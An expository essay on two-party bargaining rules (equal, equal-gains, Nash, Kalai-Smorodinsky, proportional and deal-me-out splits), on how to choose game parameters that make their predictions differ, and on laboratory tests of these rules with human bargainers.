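# Designing surplus-division games in which equal, proportional, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky splits differ

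## The division problem and the rules that compete to solve it

A division problem, which economists usually call a bargaining problem, arises when two parties can have something of value only if they agree on how to share it. An employer and a union face one over wages, and two governments face one over the terms of a trade. Both sides do better with a deal than without one, but they rank the possible deals differently. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the subject its modern form and proposed a rule for choosing one deal. Several other rules, some from later game theorists and some from much older ideas about what people deserve, often lead to different deals.

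Suppose two parties, A and B, can divide 100 points. A's work accounts for 80 of the points and B's for 20, but they receive the points only if they agree on a split. Otherwise, A gets 20 points from another arrangement and B gets nothing. B has no use for more than 50 points.

The 100 points are the pie. A party's outside option is what it gets without a deal, here 20 for A and 0 for B. The two outside options together make up the disagreement point. The surplus is the 100 − 20 − 0 = 80 points that agreement adds to what the parties would get without a deal. The limit of 50 on B's side is a cap.

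Some agreements are wasteful. If A took 40 and B took 60, 10 of B's points would be wasted, and A could have used them. The agreements worth considering are those where neither party can gain without the other losing, and together they form the frontier. In the example, the frontier runs from 100 for A and 0 for B to 50 for each, where B reaches the cap, so an even split is the best B can do.

Demuynck (2026), in the university lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions*, reduces all this to the set of payoff pairs that the parties can reach and the disagreement point. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much a party values an outcome. In the example, one usable point counts as one unit of utility for either party. The set must be convex, which means that the parties can also reach any mixture of two agreements, by drawing lots if necessary. A solution is a function that takes any such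 problem and returns one point of the set. This description doesn't include who produced what, so a rule that rewards production needs additional information.

### Six rules and their answers

In the formulas, a and b are the amounts that A and B end up with, dA and dB are their outside options, and cA and cB are their contributions. A could get at most mA while B still gets at least dB, and B could get at most mB while A still gets at least dA. Each rule picks a point on the frontier.

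| Rule | Formula | A / B | Gains of A and B over their outside options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | a = b | 50 / 50 | 30 and 50 |
| Deal-me-out | a = b, unless that leaves a party below its outside option, which it then gets exactly | 50 / 50 | 30 and 50 |
| Equal-gains split | a − dA = b − dB | 60 / 40 | 40 and 40 |
| Nash solution | largest (a − dA) × (b − dB) | 60 / 40 | 40 and 40 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) solution | (a − dA) / (mA − dA) = (b − dB) / (mB − dB) | 69.2 / 30.8 | 49.2 and 30.8 |
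| Proportional split | a / b = cA / cB | 80 / 20 | 60 and 20 |

One argument for the equal split is that neither party has a better claim to points they can get only together. Another is that the rule requires no information about either party. Critics will object that this information matters, because B ends up 50 points better off than with no deal and A only 30, although A did most of the work.

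Deal-me-out departs from equality only when a party would otherwise leave. The strategic analysis of bargaining in *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) implies this, because an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it. If A can get 20 elsewhere, A would not give up 50 to take it, so the split stays at 50/50. If A could get 70 elsewhere, the threat to leave would be credible, and A would get 70 and B 30. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) describes the outcome as the agreement closest to equality among those that leave nobody below their outside option. Described this way, deal-me-out can be read as a fairness rule as well as a prediction.

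The equal-gains split gives each party its outside option plus half of the 80-point surplus, because neither could have created any of that surplus alone. A receives 20 + 40 = 60 points and B receives 0 + 40 = 40. Theorists call this the egalitarian solution. Navarro and Veszteg remark in a footnote that "libertarian" might be a better name, presumably because the rule takes each party's outside option as given, regardless of how the party got it.

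Nash's rule picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. On the frontier b = 100 − a, so the product is (a − 20)(100 − a), which peaks midway between 20 and 100, at a = 60. There it equals 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 1,500 at 50/50 and 1,200 at 80/20. The product makes more sense as a measure of fairness when changes in the gains are expressed as percentages. Starting from the Nash agreement, any change that raises one party's gain by some percentage lowers the other's by at least as large a percentage. This fails at 80/20, where moving one point from A to B lowers A's gain by less than 2% and raises B's by 5%. The Nash agreement matches the equal-gains split here because, as Nash pointed out, the rule gives the parties the same profit when they can pay each other in money that both value alike.

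It is less clear whether Nash meant the rule as a fairness rule. In the 1950 paper he speaks of a "fair bargain", but he presents the solution as what two highly rational people should expect to get. He justifies treating them alike by their equal bargaining skill, without appealing to what either deserves.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, compared each party's gain with the largest gain it could have had. A could get at most 100 points, a gain of 80, and B could get at most 50, a gain of 50. If each receives the same fraction t of its largest gain, A gets 20 + 80t and B gets 50t. These must add up to 100, so 130t = 80 and t = 8/13, or about 61.5%. That gives A 69.2 points and B 30.8. The rationale is that both parties should settle for the same share of their largest possible gain, which the cap reduces for B.

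The proportional split follows the principle that people should get out what they put in. A produced 80 of the 100 points, so A gets 80 and B gets 20. Many people find this the most natural rule when the pie comes from work. However, it ignores outside options. If B could get 30 elsewhere, B would turn down the 20.

### Where Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky part

Game theorists defend such rules with axioms, which are properties that a solution should have in every problem. The Nash and KS solutions differ on one axiom but share three others: efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Efficiency requires that the agreement lie on the frontier. Symmetry requires that both parties get the same payoff if swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. Scale invariance, which Demuynck calls linearity, requires that the agreement stay the same if the units or the zero point of one party's utilities change.

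Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the choice to stay the same if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains possible. The cap in the example tests this by removing the agreements that give B more than 50. Without the cap, the Nash solution is 60/40, and so is the KS solution, because each party could hope to gain 80. With the cap, 60/40 is still possible and the Nash solution does not change. Under the KS solution, however, B drops from 40 to 30.8 because the cap removes agreements that neither rule would have chosen.

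Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two rational people regard a certain bargain as fair when the choice is wide, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue anything outside a narrower set that still contains it. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), an article in *Social Philosophy and Policy*, argues against the axiom while asking what bargaining theory can contribute to principles of justice. A common objection is that the lost agreements did affect what B could reasonably claim. By settling for 40, B gives up half of a possible 80 but only a fifth of a possible 50, while A gives up half in both cases.

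The axiom that replaces it in the KS solution is monotonicity. In Demuynck's version, if the set of possible agreements grows while the most that each party could get stays the same, neither party should end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. In a modified version of the example, B receives all of the first 20 points A gives up, but only half of every further point. A can still get at most 100, and B can still get at most 50, which leaves A with 20. The Nash solution gives A 70 and B 25. Removing the loss restores the original example, where every old agreement is still possible and many can be improved on. Yet the Nash solution moves to 60/40, leaving A 10 points worse off. Under the KS solution, the same change raises A from 64.4 to 69.2 and B from 27.8 to 30.8.

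A loses because each point given to B now takes less from A, so a rule that weighs one gain against the other gives B more points. An arbitrator might still find it awkward to tell A that an improvement that removed no options has left A 10 points worse off. Of the two oddities, this one looks harder to defend to the person who loses by it, although B's complaint about the cap isn't weak.

Either fourth axiom leaves exactly one solution, and the proofs show where the two solutions diverge. The proof for Nash's solution rescales the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No possible agreement can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside the triangle of pairs that sum to 2 or less. The triangle is symmetric,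 so symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) its only solution. By independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the smaller set inside the triangle.

For the KS solution, we rescale utilities so that the best each party could hope for is 1. The KS agreement then gives both parties the same utility. Next, we take the small symmetric set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and that agreement. Symmetry and efficiency again determine the answer for this set, and monotonicity extends it to the full set. Both proofs thus start from a symmetric problem whose answer is undisputed, and the controversy is over how to extend that answer to an asymmetric problem.

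### Units, and what scale invariance assumes

A barter example in Nash's paper shows what scale invariance is for. Bill and Jack own a few household objects each and have no money. In the trade with the largest product of utility gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The units are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill got the better of Jack. If all of Jack's utilities are multiplied by 2.4, both gain 12 and the same objects change hands.

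The equal and equal-gains splits do not have this property. Suppose each point is worth one dollar to A and two dollars to B. The Nash and KS solutions are still 60/40 and 69.2/30.8 points when payoffs are counted in dollars. Equal dollar gains require a − 20 = 2b, which moves the split to 73.3/26.7 points, and equal final dollar amounts require a split of 66.7/33.3. Anyone who uses these two rules therefore has to specify first what should be equal.

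Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this to two views of utility. The Nash and KS solutions presuppose that utility numbers have no concrete meaning and only encode a person's preferences, including preferences over gambles. The egalitarian solution presupposes that the numbers measure something real, such as willingness to pay. Scale invariance is also practical for economists who build models, as Navarro and Veszteg explain, because an employer and a worker then reach the same agreement whether the modeller writes the problem in wages, hours or utility.

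### The several meanings of "proportional"

"Proportional" has several meanings in the literature. Here it means shares in proportion to contributions. The game theorist Ehud Kalai used it for a family of solutions that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, which is one to one in the equal-gains split. Navarro and Veszteg's "proportional" rule takes the outside options as its reference. If that means dividing the pie in the ratio of the outside options, A would get everything in the example, because B's outside option is zero. Engineers who allocate network capacity call Nash's rule of the largest product "proportional fairness".

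Computer scientists who study the division of indivisible objects use "proportional" in another sense. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, call an allocation among n people proportional if each person gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. In one of their test cases, four pirates share a treasure that one of them values at $236. That pirate receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to that pirate, which is more than a quarter of $236, so the share meets the criterion. Many allocations can meet this minimum, and it does not depend on who did the work. With two parties, each must get at least half, so a finding that people or language models favour "proportional" allocations in this sense is not evidence that they would choose an 80/20 split.

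### Why identical parties reveal nothing

These rules all split the same pie of 100 equally when each party produced 50 points, has an outside option of 10, and can use up to 70. The equal split is 50/50 by definition, and deal-me-out keeps it because 50 is more than 10. The proportional split is 50/50 because the contributions match. Giving each party its outside option of 10 plus half of the surplus of 80 also yields 50. The Nash product (a − 10)(90 − a) peaks at a = 50. The KS solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and those gains are equal here, so each party gets 50.

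All six rules give the same split when the two parties are identical, whatever the numbers. Swapping identical parties leaves the problem unchanged, so any rule that ignores names and picks a single efficient split must give them equal shares. An experimenter who sees an agent propose 50/50 in such a game learns that it isn't trying to grab more than half, but not which of the six rules it follows. To count as identical here, the parties must also have made equal contributions. With equal outside options and no caps, a game in which A produced 80 and B 20 is symmetric by Nash's axiom, but the proportional rule would still give a different split from the other five.

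*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a wider class of games. Every impartial formula for scoring outcomes selects the same result in a symmetric game whose players can act on a shared coin toss, but reasonable formulas can conflict in an asymmetric game. The paper's minimal example has two good outcomes, one worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, the other worth 2 to each. Maximising the total selects the first outcome, prioritising the worse-off player selects the second, and maximising the product selects a fair coin toss between them.

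Stastny and colleagues consider the case where companies train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them against each other. Two systems that both aim for a deal could fail to reach one because they apply different standards of fairness, and tests on symmetric games would not have revealed the problem. Models from different developers already behave somewhat differently in negotiations. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 requested identical amounts of a shared resource in 15.9% of rounds, compared with 10.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

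## Which differences between the parties separate which rules

In the running example the parties differ in contributions, outside options and caps, so it is hard to tell which difference changed which rule's split. The table below starts with identical parties. Each contributed 50 of the 100 points, gets nothing without a deal, can use every point and values a point as much as the other does. Each later row changes one thing and gives the resulting split, with A's share first.

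| The only difference | Equal split | Deal-me-out | Equal gains | Nash | KS | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| A contributed 80, B 20 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 80/20 |
| A's outside option is 20 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 50/50 |
| A's outside option is 70 | 50/50 | 70/30 | 85/15 | 85/15 | 85/15 | 50/50 |
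| B's cap is 50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 66.7/33.3 | 50/50 |
| A point is worth $1 to A and $2 to B | 66.7/33.3 | 66.7/33.3 | 66.7/33.3 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |

All shares are in points. In the last row, the first three rules equalise dollars, while the proportional rule divides points.

Unequal contributions change only the proportional split. If the parties contribute 80% and 20%, an 80/20 answer therefore points to the proportional rule, but a 50/50 answer is consistent with five rules.

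An outside option of 20 for A moves Nash, KS and equal gains to the same 60/40 split. Someone who chooses 60/40 evidently thinks the outside option should count, but could be following any of the three rules. Raising the option to 70 separates deal-me-out from the equal split. However, the equal and proportional splits then leave A 20 points worse off than with no deal. A judge could still recommend 50/50, but A would have good reason to refuse it. No choice of numbers avoids this, because deal-me-out is by definition the equal split whenever neither party would do better by leaving than by splitting equally.

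The last row separates equal money from Nash and KS, which ignore the units. Its less obvious weakness is that someone who halves the points without looking at the dollar values also arrives at 50/50. The experiment by Navarro and Veszteg includes a game of this type, in which two participants divide 150 virtual hens and earn money from the eggs. A's hens lay one egg each and B's lay two, and both parties get 30 hens if they fail to agree. Nash and KS prescribe 75 hens each, which is also the split that participants would reach if they ignored the eggs and divided the hens equally.

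No row gives six different answers, but three rows together distinguish all six rules. These are the rows with A's outside option at 70, the cap on B and the unequal dollar values. In that order, A's share is 50, 50 and 66.7 under the equal split; 70, 50 and 66.7 under deal-me-out; 85, 50 and 66.7 under equal gains; 85, 50 and 50 under Nash; 85, 66.7 and 50 under KS; and 50, 50 and 50 under the proportional rule. Navarro and Veszteg likewise chose twelve games in which their six rules predict different sequences of agreements. This method assumes that people apply one rule throughout, which they may not do. A single game with several differences avoids that assumption but gives people more numbers to keep in mind.

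### Why a straight frontier cannot separate Nash from Kalai-Smorodinsky

Nash and KS agree in every row except the one with the cap. They give the same split whenever the frontier is a straight line between A's best agreement and B's best agreement, counting only agreements that leave neither party below its outside option.

To prove this, rescale each party's gain so that it runs from 0 at the outside option to 1 at the most the party could get. In the notation of the first table of rules,

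x = (a − dA) / (mA − dA) and y = (b − dB) / (mB − dB).

A's best agreement is then (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), and the line between them is x + y = 1. Swapping x and y leaves both this line and the disagreement point, now (0, 0), unchanged. Symmetry therefore requires x = y, and efficiency requires x + y = 1, so x = y = 1/2. Since both rules are scale invariant, we can undo the rescaling without changing the agreement. A gets the amount midway between dA and mA, and B gets the amount midway between dB and mB.

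A direct calculation gives the same result. The Nash product x(1 − x) peaks at x = 1/2, and the KS condition x = y holds on the line only at x = 1/2.

The first version of the proof is more useful because it uses only the three axioms that Nash and KS share. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls every rule that satisfies all three "standard" and points out that all standard rules choose the midpoint in these problems. Varying the outside options and the dollar values therefore cannot separate Nash from KS, or either from any other standard rule. The result does not cover equal money, because it is not scale invariant, or the proportional split, because it depends on information outside the bargaining problem.

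Nash and KS can differ only if the frontier has a cap, a kink or a curve, and even then they sometimes agree. If A and B both have a cap of 70 and no outside option, the problem is symmetric and both rules give 50/50. The symmetry can also be hard to see. Suppose A could get at most 90 and B at most 60, and the frontier consists of two straight pieces that meet at 60 for A and 40 for B. Each party gets two thirds of its maximum at the kink, so the rescaled problem is symmetric and both rules choose 60/40.

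*Coincidence of two solutions to Nash's bargaining problem* (Stambaugh, 2017) gives a complete account of when the Nash and KS rules agree. To test this by hand, a designer can find the KS agreement, add up its two rescaled gains, and look for another agreement with a larger sum. If there is none, the rules coincide, because the KS gains are equal and two numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal. If another agreement has a larger sum, moving a short way towards it from the KS agreement raises the product, so the Nash solution must lie elsewhere. With the cap of 50 on B alone, the KS gains are both 2/3, which add up to 4/3. At 50/50 the gains are 1/2 and 1, which add up to 3/2, so the rules differ.

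### How far apart a cap can push them

If neither party has an outside option, the KS solution divides the points in proportion to the most that each party could get. A cap of 50 on B makes the ratio 100 to 50. For a cap of k points on B, A gets

100² / (100 + k)

under KS. Under Nash, A gets 50 as long as k is at least 50. A lower cap moves the Nash solution as well, because B can no longer use half of the pie, and A gets 100 − k.

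A cap of 75 therefore puts KS at 57.1/42.9, only 7.1 points from Nash. A cap of 50 separates them by 16.7 points, the largest gap possible. Tightening the cap to 25 brings them closer again, with A's share at 80 under KS and 75 under Nash. If A has an outside option, the same calculation applies to the surplus, and a cap on B separates the two rules by at most one sixth of the surplus, when the cap is half of it. In the running example, where the surplus is 80, a cap of 40 would have put KS at 73.3/26.7 and kept Nash at 60/40. The cap of 50 separates them by only 9.2 points.

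By one natural measure, a more elaborate frontier would not separate Nash and KS further than the game with a cap of 50 on B alone. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, rescales gains as above and defines the distance between two rules as the largest straight-line distance between their answers in any convex problem. For Nash and KS this distance is √5/6, or about 0.373, and that game attains it, with Nash gains of (1/2, 1) and KS gains of (2/3, 2/3).

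In the proof, the KS answer is fixed at (x, x) and the Nash answer is (p, q), with p < x < q. The set of agreements is convex, so it contains the line segment from (p, q) to (1, 0). This segment cannot pass above (x, x), which is on the frontier, so q / (1 − p + q) ≤ x. The Nash answer has the largest product, so the product cannot increase when moving from (p, q) towards (x, x), which gives 2pq / (p + q) ≥ x. The point farthest from (x, x) that satisfies both conditions is (1/2, x / (2 − 2x)) when x is at most 2/3, and (x / (2 − x), 1) when x is larger. This distance is greatest at x = 2/3.

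Stastny and colleagues illustrate degrees of disagreement with a different quantity, the gap between the highest total payoff and the highest payoff that the worse-off party can get. That gap is a poor guide to how well a test separates the rules, which depends on the distance between the splits they recommend. When two identical parties divide 100 points, the highest total is 100 and the most the worse-off party can get is 50, a gap of 50, yet a 50/50 split achieves both.

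I would not use a cap of exactly 50. At that cap, the Nash split gives B everything B can use, so someone who simply fills B up to the cap would appear to be following Nash. With a cap of 60, filling B up to the cap gives 40/60, Nash gives 50/50 and KS gives 62.5/37.5. This reduces the separation between Nash and KS to 12.5 points, which seems acceptable.

A soft cap, beyond which extra units are worth less but still something, separates the rules less than a hard cap does. Navarro and Veszteg put a 66% tax on one party's earnings above a limit in seven of their games. Out of 150 hens, Nash and KS differ by nine in two of these games and by three in the other five. They don't differ in the five untaxed games, as the proof requires. One of the nine-hen games taxes A's earnings above 75, with equally productive hens and outside options of 30 hens each. Nash gives 75/75 and KS gives 66/84. If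 A couldn't earn anything above 75, KS would give 60/90 and the rules would differ by 15 hens, one sixth of the surplus of 90. The tax has a smaller effect because A keeps a third of the extra earnings, so the most A could gain falls from 90 to about 60 instead of 45.

A limit on the buyer's money can also curve the frontier. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023) had a buyer and a seller agree on both a quantity and a payment. If the buyer has plenty of money, the two can choose the quantity that creates the largest surplus and use the payment to divide that surplus. Each unit of money moves one unit of gain from buyer to seller, so the frontier is straight. If the buyer has too little money, the seller can gain more only if they trade a smaller quantity, which shrinks the total surplus. The frontier then curves, and the Nash and equal-gains rules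 prescribe different trades.

The design of this experiment doesn't support the claim that people prefer something closer to KS, although Steinerberger cites it as evidence for that. Duffy and colleagues left KS out of the comparison, partly because it responds to the money limit much as Nash does. Their game also cannot separate equal gains from deal-me-out, because both outside options are zero. Risk aversion can also curve the frontier, but an experimenter cannot set it as directly as a cap or a budget.

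### Accidental coincidences

Differences that each separate two rules can cancel out when a designer combines them. Suppose A keeps its outside option of 20, and the cap moves from B to A and is set at 70. A could now gain at most 50 and B at most 80. KS gives each party 80/130 of its maximum gain, for a split of 50.8/49.2, less than a point from the equal split. The outside option raises A's share, and the cap lowers it by almost as much. An experimenter who saw a 50/50 split in this game could not tell whether the parties were dividing equally or following KS and rounding. With a cap of 68, the two rules would give exactly the same split.

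In the first table of this section, KS and equal money give different splits when B's usable points are capped, and also when a point is worth twice as much to B. But in a game with both differences, the two rules give the same 66.7/33.3 split. B can use 50 points worth $2 each and A can use 100 points worth $1 each, so each could earn at most $100. KS gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum, which here means the same amount of money.

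KS can also match the proportional split. Without outside options, it divides the pie in the ratio of the parties' maximums, so a cap of 50 on B gives the same 2:1 split as contributions of 66.7 and 33.3. A story could easily produce this overlap by accident, for example if B runs a smaller workshop that both makes less and can use less. Caps can also resemble debts. Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, treated the division of a bankrupt estate as a bargaining problem and derived old rules for paying creditors from bargaining solutions. If creditors claim 100 and 50 from an estate of 100, and no one may receive more than their claim, the claims work as caps. Nash pays 50 to each, while KS pays in proportion to the claims. If the wording makes a cap sound like a debt, people may choose 66.7/33.3 because they think debts should be paid proportionally, without caring about anyone's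 largest possible gain.

Different rules often give the same split, even in careful designs. Of the twelve games in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, only two give six different splits, and the closest splits are two hens apart in one game and three in the other. The same split can also satisfy different rules in different games. When A's hens lay two eggs and B's lay one, with outside options of 90 and 30 hens, a 100/50 division gives equal gains in money. If B's hens lay two eggs and A's lay one, with the same outside options, 100/50 gives equal earnings. Pooling all the 100/50 agreements would therefore mix two rules.

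### Choosing the numbers

A designer can avoid most of these problems by calculating the splits before running the game. The designer first lists the rules that the game should distinguish, including crude ones such as halving the points, then computes what each rule prescribes for a given set of numbers and finds the two splits that are closest together. The next step is to vary the outside options, caps, contributions and values per point to make this smallest separation as large as possible. Maximising the average separation would be a mistake, because the average can be large while two of the rules coincide. In the running example, the splits range from 50/50 to 80/20, but the smallest separation is zero because Nash and equal gains both give 60/40.

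Each split that a rule prescribes must also be feasible and give both parties at least their outside options. The game that caps A at 70 fails this check if A contributed 80 points, because the proportional rule would give A ten points that A cannot use. If nobody chose 80/20 in that game, they might have been avoiding the waste rather than rejecting the rule. The check also excludes every game that separates deal-me-out from the equal split, because the two differ only when the equal split leaves one party below its outside option. Testing that distinction therefore requires a second game, in which one party would refuse the equal split.

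The failed game works better if A contributed 70 of the points and a point is worth $3 to A and $1 to B. A's outside option stays at 20 points and A's cap at 70.

| Rule | Condition | A / B in points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split in money, also deal-me-out | 3a = b | 25 / 75 |
| Equal gains in money | 3(a − 20) = b | 40 / 60 |
| KS | (a − 20) / 50 = b / 80 | 50.8 / 49.2 |
| Nash | largest (a − 20) × b | 60 / 40 |
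| Proportional | a / b = 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |

All five answers are possible, and each leaves A with at least 20 points. The closest two are KS and Nash, 9.2 points apart. Fine-tuning the game to use an outside option of 15, a cap of 67.5 and contributions of 67.5 and 32.5 raises this smallest separation only to 10.

The table omits the crude rule of halving the points, though, and the game cannot separate that rule from KS. Halving the points gives 50/50, and KS gives 50.8/49.2. The unequal dollar values moved equal money away from KS, but halving the points now gives nearly the same split as KS. To separate all six answers, we can lower A's outside option to 15 and A's cap to 58, and let A contribute 18 points and B 82. A's share is then 18 under the proportional rule, 25 under equal money, 36.3 under equal gains, 43.6 under KS, 50 under halving the points and 57.5 under Nash. The smallest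 separation falls to 6.4 points. Adding rules generally reduces separation because more answers have to fit on the same frontier, so it makes sense to include only rules that someone might plausibly follow.

Experimenters in neighbouring fields use similar calculations to choose their designs. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) selects the experiment in which competing models of behaviour differ most in the data they predict. Its measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, reflects how badly one model predicts the data that another would generate. Unlike a distance in points, it accounts for the scatter in people's choices. A ten-point gap between two rules' predictions is plenty if people follow a rule exactly, but may be too small if they follow it loosely. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*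 (2026), an automated agent proposes experiments, and the system accepts one only if the predictions of two theories differ by more than a set threshold. For division games, a threshold has the advantage of yielding many acceptable games with different numbers instead of a single best one.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, tested whether the way an experimenter collects players' choices affects what they choose. In these games, two players take turns either to end the game with the larger payoff or to pass. After a pilot with 16 participants, the researchers fitted a model and computed the predicted effect for a range of payoffs. For each type of game, they chose a round payoff close to the one with the largest predicted effect, and another where the model predicted almost none. The second serves as a useful control, or quasi-placebo, because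 a large effect there would count against the model.

The equivalent for a division game is a cap that doesn't bind. If A's outside option is 20 and B has none, B can't get more than 80 in an acceptable deal, so a cap of 85 on B doesn't change what any rule prescribes. If people still give B less than they would in the same game without a cap, they are reacting to the mention of a limit. The same reaction could be mistaken for KS reasoning in the game where the cap is 50.

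## Outside options, caps and unequal value per unit: tests on human bargainers

Experiments on these games began before the KS solution appeared in print. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms against a 1973 version of Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative. They seated pairs of male students across a table from each other and offered each pair a dollar if they could agree how to split it. Ten pairs faced no other condition. In another ten, one player could take no more than 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips instead, each worth two cents to one player and one cent to the other.

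Within each group, all ten pairs reached the same agreement. The pairs with a cap split the dollar 50/50, like the pairs without one, although KS would have given the capped player 37.5 cents. The pairs dividing chips gave 20 to the player who earned two cents per chip and 40 to the other, so both earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen had predicted 30 chips each, as Nash and KS prescribe. They attributed the result to a norm of equity, which leads people to compare their earnings.

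The cap result counts against only KS, while the chip result counts against both KS and Nash. Neither result distinguishes between equal gains, deal-me-out and the equal split, because no bargainer had an outside option.

### Twelve ways to divide 150 hens

Navarro and Veszteg varied outside options along with other features of the game. They recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. In each round the computer paired two strangers, who had five minutes to divide the 150 hens. They could chat freely and make as many proposals as they liked, and an on-screen calculator showed what both would earn from any split. Each egg was worth one euro cent in Paris and one yen in Tokyo. If time ran out or either player quit, both got their outside options.

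Everyone played the games in the same order, with a new partner each time. About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and almost all of those pairs divided every hen. In game 1, where the parties were identical, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally.

Three of the other games change one thing each. In game 2, B's hens lay two eggs and A's lay one. In game 11, A's outside option is 90 hens and B's is 30, whereas both are 30 in the other two games. In game 12, A pays a 66% tax on earnings above 75. The table shows each rule's split in hens, with A's share first, and the number of pairs that agreed on exactly that split.

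| Rule | Game 2: B's hens lay two eggs | Game 11: A has the better outside option | Game 12: A pays a tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 100/50 (59 pairs) | 75/75 (14) | 75/75 (80) |
| Deal-me-out | 100/50 (59) | 90/60 (3) | 75/75 (80) |
| Equal gains in money | 90/60 (5) | 105/45 (15) | 75/75 (80) |
| Nash | 75/75 (15) | 105/45 (15) | 75/75 (80) |
| KS | 75/75 (15) | 105/45 (15) | 66/84 (0) |
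| All agreements | 92 | 76 | 86 |

Nobody produced the hens, so these games cannot test a split in proportion to contributions.

Game 2 repeats the test with the poker chips, and most pairs again equalised money. Of the pairs that agreed, 20 of 41 in Paris and 39 of 51 in Tokyo gave 50 hens to the party with two eggs per hen and 100 to the other, so each earned 100. Only 15 pairs chose the Nash and KS split of 75 hens each, and some of those may just have halved the hens.

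The other games show the same tendency. Across all twelve, one more egg per hen on a party's own side reduced its share by 16 hens on average, and one more egg per hen on the other side increased it by almost 20. Scale invariance requires both effects to be zero. Equalizing earnings fully would require a shift of 25 hens in a game like game 2.

In late 2018, Navarro and Veszteg ran the games again with 84 new participants, who divided tokens with different exchange rates instead of hens. They report that all their findings held up. The effects did go in the same direction, but the adjustment for unequal value was about a third smaller, at 11 or 12 tokens. Perhaps people can picture the other person's earnings more easily from eggs than from an exchange rate.

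### Caps, taxes and short budgets

The tax in game 12 works like the 60-cent cap, and it had as little effect. Of 86 pairs, 80 chose 75/75 and none chose the KS split of 66/84. Three of the other six pairs chose 70/80, a small step toward KS.

An even split that four rules share is easy to agree on, though. In the other six taxed games, both Nash and KS differ from equal money. There, 82 of 526 agreements match Nash exactly and four match KS, but two features of the design favour Nash. First, the Nash splits are round numbers such as 75/75 and 105/45, while KS gives 78/72 or 102/48. Second, Navarro and Veszteg set every tax threshold at what the taxed party earns under Nash. A pair that gives this party as many hens as it can have tax-free therefore reaches the Nash split without considering anyone's gains.

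Two comparisons suggest that this happened often. Game 8 is the same as game 4 except that the roles are swapped and the party with the worse hens and the worse outside option pays a tax. Exact Nash splits rose from 1 of 82 agreements in game 4 to 17 of 82 in game 8, although by Nash's own axiom the tax should make no difference, because the Nash split remains possible. Games 5 and 10 differ in the same way, except that the taxed party has the better hens. Nash splits rose from 9 of 91 agreements to 28 of 95. Many of the pairs that agreed on Nash splits in the taxed games were probably avoiding the tax.

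The taxed party also earned about 11 units less in games 8 and 10 than the other differences between the games would explain. Navarro and Veszteg count this in favour of monotonicity, the axiom behind KS. It is only weak evidence for KS itself, because the equal split, deal-me-out and equal gains also satisfy monotonicity.

A cap may matter more when the parties have another reason to see themselves as unequal. In *Effect of reduced opportunities on bargaining outcomes*, Banerjee (2020) had Indian students negotiate over Skype, some under usernames that showed their rank on a test, and restricted the possible splits for some pairs. Banerjee concludes that independence of irrelevant alternatives holds only in symmetric games. The restriction had no significant effect among pairs without ranks, but the evidence that it mattered among pairs with ranks is thin. For those pairs, a simple comparison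 of the favoured party's share with and without the restriction gives a p-value of 0.06.

Duffy and colleagues capped the buyer's money rather than either player's share. Each pair had two minutes to agree on a quantity and a payment, and could not chat. A quantity q was worth 74.2 × q^0.6 points to the buyer and cost the seller 8.2 × q^1.52 points to produce, and each token of payment was worth one point. The surplus is largest at 4 units, where it is 103 points.

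Some buyers had 315 tokens, more than they could need. Others had 60 or 30, less than it costs the seller to make 4 units. Under any of the rules, a buyer with 60 or 30 tokens spends them all, so the buyer and seller bargain over quantity. Equal gains require a small trade, while the Nash split has a larger trade with unequal gains. The table shows the buyer's gain first.

| Buyer's tokens | Equal gains | Nash | KS | Average agreement |
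|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5 / 51.5 | 51.5 / 51.5 | 51.5 / 51.5 | 51.1 / 51.0 |
| 60 | 41.7 / 41.7 | 58.2 / 33.3 | 60.0 / 32.2 | 42.1 / 40.7 |
| 30 | 26.0 / 26.0 | 54.4 / 19.6 | 56.9 / 17.7 | 28.1 / 25.1 |

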